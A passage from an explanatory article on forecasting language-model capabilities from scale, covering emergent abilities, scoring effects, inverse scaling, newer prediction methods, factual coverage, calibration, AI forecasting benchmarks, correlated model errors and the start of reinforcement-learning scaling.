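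They also replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, as in Hoffmann's formula but without a floor. That version predicted held-out runs to within 1.8 points on average, including runs with 160 training tokens per parameter.

This is good evidence that the direct method works for short extrapolations, but a factor of 6.7 is much less than Gadre's 20 or OpenAI's 1,000. The fits also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy, so this method too works only once models have begun to show a skill. The curves also don't apply to other training data. Models that Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4, a collection of web text, did no better than chance on code and mathematics.

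### Abilities that appear suddenly

All of these methods assume that small models show the beginning of a trend. In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which they did not. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the small models' scores. On a chart, the score stays near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then climbs well above it:

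| Ability | Model that first showed it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
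| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The Word in Context test shows how such a plateau can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective. They suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, after training with about eight times as much compute.

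Some techniques also helped only at scale. Asking a model to reason step by step improved results only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Training models to follow instructions improved performance on new tasks in models with about 100 billion parameters but worsened it in those with 8 billion or fewer. Another team soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues stressed that these thresholds are not fixed and that better data could lower them.

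### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. They argue that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while smoother metrics show steady and predictable gains (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

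Their simplest case, which Gadre and colleagues summarise, is a task in which the model must produce a sequence of tokens exactly. Suppose the answer has k tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p if all the earlier ones are right. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p^k. The loss on the answer tokens is −log p, so p equals e^(−loss). In the following invented case, this loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

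| Relative compute | Loss per answer token | One token correct, p | All 10 tokens correct, p¹⁰ | All 30 tokens correct, p³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 45% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 67% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |
| 100 | 0.200 | 82% | 14% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 47% |

Accuracy per token rises at every step, but by less each time. The score for complete 10-token answers stays near zero for the first two models, then climbs by 12 to 24 points with each tenfold increase in compute. With 30-token answers, the score starts to climb later. Matching the 10-token score requires a third of the loss per token, which takes about 38 times as much compute. The model itself improves gradually in both cases. If a researcher gave credit for each correct token, the curve would follow the values in the column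 for p.

Small tests make the jump look sharper. The smallest model in the table solves a 10-token problem about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions. More questions or more attempts per question would show that it can sometimes succeed.

The example also suggests why logarithms of scores are easier to predict. The negative logarithm of p^k is k times the loss per token. If that loss follows a power law in compute, the negative logarithm of the score follows one with the same exponent, which is the form of the direct method's formula. An answer three times as long triples A and leaves α unchanged. This doesn't prove the formula for a whole benchmark, which averages over questions of very different difficulty. Probabilities multiply in the same way when an agent has to get many actions right in a row.

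### What scoring leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks with sudden gains, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still at chance. But they thought scoring could explain only part of the pattern, because many of their examples are classification tasks, where the model picks one of a few options and its score doesn't depend on a long product of probabilities. The smooth loss also didn't show at what scale the score would begin to rise.

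In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found loss thresholds that remained when they changed the scoring method. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, accuracy rose steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

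Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams by the probability the model gave the correct option, a measure that can change by any small amount. This probability stayed flat and then rose at about the same loss. They also tried the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random with full confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

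The three models followed the same curve of score against loss, whatever their size. Another 28 smaller models, each with a different combination of size and data, mostly fell on the same curves. Du and colleagues therefore proposed to define emergence by loss rather than size. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss lack it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, so other developers can't use it as a warning level for their own models.

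Chance in training may also matter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed. The models had learned addition and were tested on longer numbers than they had trained on. Their results fell into separate clusters, even when the researchers used a continuous measure, scoring each answer by its worst-predicted token. Training only one model at each size can therefore show a sudden jump in performance, where averaging over many runs would show the chance of success rising gradually.

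Scoring can create jumps when a long answer must be exactly right, but the loss thresholds and the clusters are evidence that it doesn't create all of them. Both fit the theory of Michaud and colleagues, in which a model learns each skill abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly. Jumps that come from scoring can also matter in practice, because a user who needs a working program gains little from one with 90% of its tokens right.

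### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict than loss, even though the questions need no long answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this difficulty to the incorrect answer choices. They tested five families of open models on 12 benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

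Scoring a multiple-choice answer starts with the log-probability of the correct answer, among everything the model could write. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the correlation between this log-probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step divides the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options listed, and only about 40% of the questions then had a correlation that high. The last step marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability, which weakened the correlation further.

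Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option in a four-option question. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets the whole 0.6, the model answers incorrectly. The correct option's probability is 0.4 in both cases, so forecasting it isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

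Larger models usually gave more probability to both the correct option and the wrong ones, perhaps because they had learned what a plausible answer looks like. But at any given probability for the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift in probability between wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one. Switching to the Brier score didn't solve the problem, because that score also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option of each question, but don't know whether these trends would extrapolate.

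### How often prediction fails

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had selected 17. They checked whether the scores on each task followed a straight line when plotted against a transformation of the loss, such as perplexity. The scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

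The two studies used the same models, but their results don't contradict each other because Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over tasks that small models could already do, while Lourie and colleagues looked at every task separately. The 39% comes from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, some of which were still guessing on the harder tests, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all tasks that researchers can predict. Tasks where performance rose abruptly also counted as failures, even though an S-curve described them better than a straight line did.

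More seriously, the trend can depend on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but improved steadily in another project that trained on some of the same data. The two projects used different models, prompts and numbers of answer options per question.

The text used to measure loss can also change which training collection looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another collection, RedPajama, using a test of conversational questions. When loss was measured on web text, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code.

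Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and others in which loss corresponded to capability across changes in scale, settings, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the data were fixed. Du and colleagues found a similar result across model sizes. The link is therefore weakest for models trained on different data, which is the comparison competing developers would most like to make.

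### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, larger models score lower than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports examples collected through a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, inverse scaling can happen when a wrong answer is a more probable continuation of the text than the right one. A larger model is better at predicting text, so it gives the wrong answer more consistently.

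One of the prize's tasks, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a woman had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50. She took the bet and won. On average, the bet would lose $85, so the right answer is no. The prompt first gives several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Their answers are correct, but they also fit the simpler rule that a bet was right if it won. Among several earlier OpenAI models, the larger ones did worse on this task.

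GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already reported similar reversals, in which scores fall with size and then rise again. OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training method, so we can't tell whether scale alone caused the reversal. But extending the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction. A falling score in small models is therefore weak evidence that much larger models will fail, as was the flat score on Word in Context.

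### Newer methods

Three groups published new methods in 2026, each aimed at a different weakness of the standard approach. One weakness is that a benchmark score treats all questions alike. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrowed a method from the theory behind standardised exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty z, and in its simplest form predicts the chance of a correct answer as

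1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. A refined version adds a number for how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. Truong and colleagues found that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The chance of answering any one question correctly therefore follows an S-curve, which starts to rise at higher compute for harder questions. A benchmark's score should rise steeply if its questions are about equally hard, and gradually if their difficulty varies widely.

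Once they had measured each question's difficulty on existing models, they could estimate a new model's ability from 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark, or 500 instead of 37,682 for all ten. They tested the method on 6,612 saved versions of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, by predicting which of two training datasets would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. The method matched the best conventional method on three benchmarks and beat the alternatives on four. It produced no usable trend on the remaining three, because nearly all their questions were equally difficult and equally informative. Abilities estimated on easy science questions also predicted the curve for hard ones.

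Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) says the method could save millions of dollars in training costs. The method directly reduces only the number of test questions needed, and a developer still has to train the small models. It also needs question difficulties measured on earlier models, so it can't be used on a brand-new benchmark.

The average loss also discards information. Two models can have the same average even if one predicts every token moderately well and the other predicts half of them very well and the rest poorly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fitted formula with a small neural network. The network takes the probabilities that a model gives to 256,000 individual tokens and the model's benchmark scores during the first 20% of its training, and predicts the scores for the rest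 of the run.

Hu and colleagues trained the network on 144 public training runs and tested it on others. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve from loss to accuracy. The S-curve had an advantage because the researchers gave it the true later losses instead of making it predict them. The network also picked the better of two models 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the S-curve. The network's 80% uncertainty range contained 77.6% of the results.

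Much of the improvement over the S-curve came from the early scores. On MMLU, the S-curve had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the full network and 2.1 for a version without any loss information. Token probabilities mattered more on HellaSwag, where they cut the error from 0.9 to 0.5 points. The method needs a run that is already under way, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

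The third weakness is that most forecasts concern models fresh from pretraining, while users get models that have gone through further training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated what developers can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute after that later training. They gathered scores for about 7,000 models and fitted an S-curve that 98% of the models at each level of compute should fall below. They then checked whether the curve still held for models released in the following months:

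| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult mathematics | 54% | No, the attainable score kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
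| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 42% | Yes |

"Yes" means that the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share was off by 2.2 points, a modest improvement on the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only at compute levels that both groups covered, so this test shows how well the curves hold over time but not whether they predict the scores of larger models.

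In these results, pretraining left the most room for improvement on mathematics and instruction-following, where models fresh from pretraining scored far below the limit attainable with further training. On MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, they already scored close to that limit. Larger pretrained models often scored lower than smaller ones from other families, while the limit rose much more consistently with compute. For skills like mathematics and instruction-following, pretraining compute therefore predicts the score a model can reach with further training better than its score beforehand.

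## What lower loss says about an agent's information

An exam score measures how often a model picks the right option. An agent acts on its answers, so it also needs to know which ones to rely on. Suppose an agent has to choose a supplier for a small factory. The prices it reports should be correct (accuracy), and it should know about obscure local firms as well as famous ones (coverage). About 80% of the claims it is 80% sure of should be true (calibration). If it can't find a delivery date, it should say so rather than invent one (honesty about what it doesn't know).

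An agent can have some of the qualities of accuracy, coverage and calibration without the others. A forecaster that gives every yes-or-no question a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes, but its forecasts don't help anyone tell which ones are. A model that answers only questions about capital cities may be accurate and well calibrated but know little about anything else. The loss combines all three qualities into one number, averaged over a large body of text.

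### Loss as average error of belief

A model's "belief" here means the probability it assigns. After some passage, let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next, and q(x) the model's probability. The average loss at that point is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The two sides are equal because log(p/q) = log p − log q, so the log p terms cancel. Averaged over all passages, the terms on the right are the irreducible loss (the entropy) and the reducible loss (the divergence). The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for what comes next are from the true ones, so the reducible loss is the average error in those probabilities.

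Under Besiroglu's refit, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.143 nats. This means it gives the actual next token, on geometric average, e^(−0.143), or 87%, of the probability that a perfect predictor would give it. This share grows by less with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 91% with 10²⁵ FLOP, 94% with 10²⁶ and 96% with 10²⁷.

A bet shows what such errors cost. An event has a 60% chance of happening in each round. Four bettors start with $100 and bet all their money every round, dividing it between "yes" and "no" according to their beliefs. Money on the right outcome doubles, and the rest is lost. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, analysed this kind of betting in 1956. If "yes" comes up 60 times in 100 rounds, the bettors end up with:

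| Believed chance of "yes" | Divergence from the truth, nats per round | Money after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | $749 |
| 50% | 0.020 | $100 |
| 70% | 0.023 | $78 |
| 90% | 0.311 | Less than a cent |

Each round, a bettor falls behind the best-informed one by a factor of e raised to the divergence. The bettor who is 10 points too confident does worse than the one who knows nothing and splits the money equally, and being 30 points too confident is ruinous.

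A lower loss would be worth money to someone who bet on every token in this way. An agent makes far fewer bets, and some matter much more than others. If its probabilities are wrong but still favour the better of two suppliers, the error does no harm, but a single false belief about a safety certificate could lose the whole contract.

### Rare facts

Suppose one token in 1,000 states a fact that an agent will need, and further training raises the probability the model assigns to each of these tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent would go from mostly wrong to mostly right about these facts, but the average loss would fall by only ln(9)/1,000, or 0.0022 nats. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by more than 20 times that amount.

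Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can hold. They invented biographies for up to 20 million people and chose birth dates, universities and other details at random, so that no model could work them out by reasoning. Choosing the details at random also made it possible to calculate how much information each one contains. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities, for example, contains about 16 bits.

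Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their size or shape. Those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. A birth date is about 16 bits, so it takes up about 8 parameters if the training text mentions it often and 16 if it is rarer. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

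Real training text is less favourable because most of it contains few useful facts. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as models trained without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored somewhat less than the models trained without junk did after 100. Starting the useful text with a special token, much as a web page might start with its site's name, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

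Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found the same dependence on exposure in real text. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest model they tested, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

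People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on questions about rare facts, so these questions are probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, which suggests that the documents caused the difference.

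Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with model size. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, it rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend to estimate how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy. Their introduction gives a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters, while their analysis gives more than a quintillion (10¹⁸). Collecting more web text would not help much, because different collections cover mostly the same facts.

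Newer models still follow this pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from common knowledge to the research field of a scientist with a few dozen citations. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted the score better than the number of parameters active for each token, so facts seem to be spread over the whole network.

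Li also tested whether factual knowledge at a fixed model size improved over time. On reasoning benchmarks, the capability that fits into a given number of parameters has doubled about every 3.5 months, by one published estimate. If factual knowledge followed the same trend, scores at a fixed size should have risen by 1.3 points a month. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li sorted the questions with a ladder of increasingly large models and dropped those that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one missed. This favours large models somewhat and could exaggerate the effect of size, but it doesn't obviously explain the lack of progress over time.

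Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in coverage. By the refitted formula, a model with 24 billion parameters can match the loss of one with 96 billion if it trains on far more text. Li's trend predicts that the smaller model would score almost 10 points lower on these questions. The trend doesn't account for the amount of training, and seeing the same facts more often might make up part of the difference. But developers who train smaller models to save inference compute probably give up some rare knowledge.

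### Which gaps close with scale

Subjects and groups of people can also fall behind without much effect on the average. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, divided the loss on one kind of text by the loss on another and fitted a power law to the ratio:

G(C) = γ × C^Δβ.

C is training compute, γ sets the size of the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two scaling exponents. If Δβ is negative, the weaker area improves faster and the gap closes. If it is positive, the gap widens, even though the loss falls in both areas.

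Held and colleagues trained 255 models on three text collections, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. As compute grew, the gaps in loss between the academic subjects in MMLU mostly closed. On a collection of openly licensed text, the loss for the humanities was 29% worse than for science and mathematics at the smallest budget, and within 5% at the largest. On one collection of filtered web pages, the gap narrowed only from 21% to 12%.

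As compute grew, models improved at different rates on different regional varieties of English. Compared with performance on American English, performance on Canadian English caught up slightly with each tenfold increase in compute, performance on Singaporean English stayed about level, and performance on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind by 0.3% to 0.9%. Models improved faster on varieties with more internet users. For an agent that works with Nigerian suppliers, a falling average loss would overstate how much its model had improved on the text it has to read.

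These were small models, and exam subjects are well covered on the web. The convergence in MMLU scores is therefore little evidence of how well models know obscure facts within a subject. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, also concludes that the usual evaluations hide failures on such facts.

### Predicting text and telling the truth

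In the formula for loss, p is the probability that people write something, which can differ from the probability that it is true. Suppose 40% of pages that discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon state that it is. When asked this question, a model with no reducible loss would answer "yes" 40% of the time. If a weaker model answered "yes" only 20% of the time, further training would lower its loss and make it less truthful.

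In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested language models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception or superstition. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

The trend did not last, and Gopher beat chance on a multiple-choice version of the test a few months later. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and later training on human feedback produced most of the improvement. A large model can predict both the myth and its correction, and further training can make it give the correction, but pretraining loss doesn't measure which one it gives.

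### Calibration and confident errors

Pretraining rewards calibration, because overconfident predictions raise a model's loss. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to estimate whether they could answer a question, with some success on new kinds of questions.

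Post-training can undo this. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-4's confidence on a subset of MMLU differed from its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average before post-training and by about 7 points afterwards. Although post-training made the model more useful, its probabilities became a worse guide to which answers to trust.

Even a well-calibrated model can hallucinate, meaning that it fluently states falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining makes some of these errors unavoidable. For example, a model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it has to have learned the date. The researchers expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once.

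Such a model could still answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way benchmarks are usually scored discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average. Developers who train for high scores therefore end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

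In Li's results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% when wrong answers carried no penalty, Opus 4.7 scored 67.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. The later models declined to answer far more often, and a mild penalty for wrong answers largely reversed the order. Li concludes that the drop probably reflects a change in when the models refuse, not a loss of knowledge. A factuality score is hard to interpret unless it separates wrong answers from refusals.

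### Forecasting real events

Questions about the future test an agent's information more directly, because the answers can't be in the training data and the forecaster has to give a probability. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws new questions from two kinds of sources. Dataset questions are about, for example, whether riots in a country will become more frequent. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

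ForecastBench uses the Brier score in its simplest form, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In 2024, the best models did about as well as members of the public and clearly worse than superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

By October 2025, the gap between the best models and superforecasters had narrowed. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports difficulty-adjusted scores, where lower is better, of 0.131 for GPT-4, 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so if compute alone explained the improvement, a tenfold increase would improve the score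 by about 0.023 points. The true effect is probably smaller, since better data and reinforcement learning also helped.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

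Part of that performance comes from information that other people produced. ForecastBench shows most entrants the current market price, which is itself a good forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, as Bastani and colleagues found. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. The scale runs to 100, and always answering 50% scores 50:

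| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own runs of standard models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The standard models did little better than a constant forecast of 50% when they weren't given the price. Most of them would have done better by copying the price when they had it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested on its own.

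The human baseline is also old, since the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and they answered different questions from the newest systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison sets improving machines against a single past measurement of human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

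A competition run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means that the professionals were ahead:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
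| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences are too small to show that either side was better. But professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking, so the best people may still be ahead of the best single bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company.

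Some earlier claims of parity deserve less weight. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results indistinguishable from superforecasters' results, partly on questions from Karger's original 2024 set. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that tests on questions whose outcomes are already known often leak information, for example when a search returns a page written after the event.

The best AI systems are now about as good as skilled human forecasters on ordinary yes-or-no questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. He also points out that conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, remain difficult. An agent that chooses between actions needs conditional forecasts, because it has to predict what will happen if it takes each one.

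### Several agents consulted together

A user who doubts one agent's estimate can ask several and take the average. Suppose n agents make estimates whose errors have the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between any two of them. The variance of the sum is nσ² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

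| Number of agents | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.3 | Variance if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If the agents' errors are independent, averaging the estimates of 20 agents reduces the variance by 95%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction can't exceed 40% however many agents there are, and five agents already achieve most of that. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the agents share, such as a bias in the same direction.

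In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, especially after training to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

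Correlated errors also make the common practice of having one model grade another less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not identify which one. Weak members can also lower a group's score. In the Metaculus competition, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the best ten.

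Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because they offer only a few wrong answers. When Li asked open questions about rare facts, successive releases in the GPT-5 series gave the same wrong answer less than 10% of the time. If separately trained models disagree about an obscure fact, that could therefore be a useful warning that one of them has invented it. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, especially on topics where misconceptions are common.

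### What search adds

A search tool gives an agent facts that its model never stored. Kandpal and colleagues added three Wikipedia paragraphs, chosen by a simple keyword search, to each question. Accuracy improved for both common and rare facts, but most for rare ones. When they instead supplied a paragraph that contained the answer, models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. The keyword search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact, so accuracy with search still depended on how common a fact was, but less than it did without search.

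By Li's trend, a model would have to be ten times as large to gain 16 points on obscure questions, but an agent can find the missing fact on a single page by searching. Search can also find events that happened after training ended, and it gives the user a source to check. This matters a great deal for forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the typical AI superforecaster as an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process.

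Search can make agents' errors more correlated, because agents that read the same false page will make the same error. A larger model may be better at recognising an unreliable source, so scale and search can complement each other.

Using search well also depends on calibration, because an agent has to decide when to look something up. Suppose a search costs $1 and always finds the right answer, while acting on a false belief costs $20. The agent should search whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. If it is 97% confident but right only 70% of the time, it will skip the search and lose $6 on average.

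## Separate scaling curves for reinforcement learning and for thinking time

Hoffmann's formula predicts only the pretraining loss. It has no term for reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining, or for inference compute, which doesn't change the parameters. So OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 could have about the same pretraining loss but very different scores on problems. To forecast gains from RL or thinking time, researchers have to fit separate curves to those scores.

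### One step of RL training

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted such curves for RL in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. In each step of their standard set-up, a model wrote 16 solutions to each of 48 math problems, with each solution up to about 14,000 tokens long. A program compared every final answer with the known one and gave a reward of +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The training algorithm then subtracted the average reward for that problem from each solution's reward.

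Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The average reward is −0.5, and subtracting it from each reward gives +1.5 for each right solution and −0.5 for each wrong one. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong solutions less probable.

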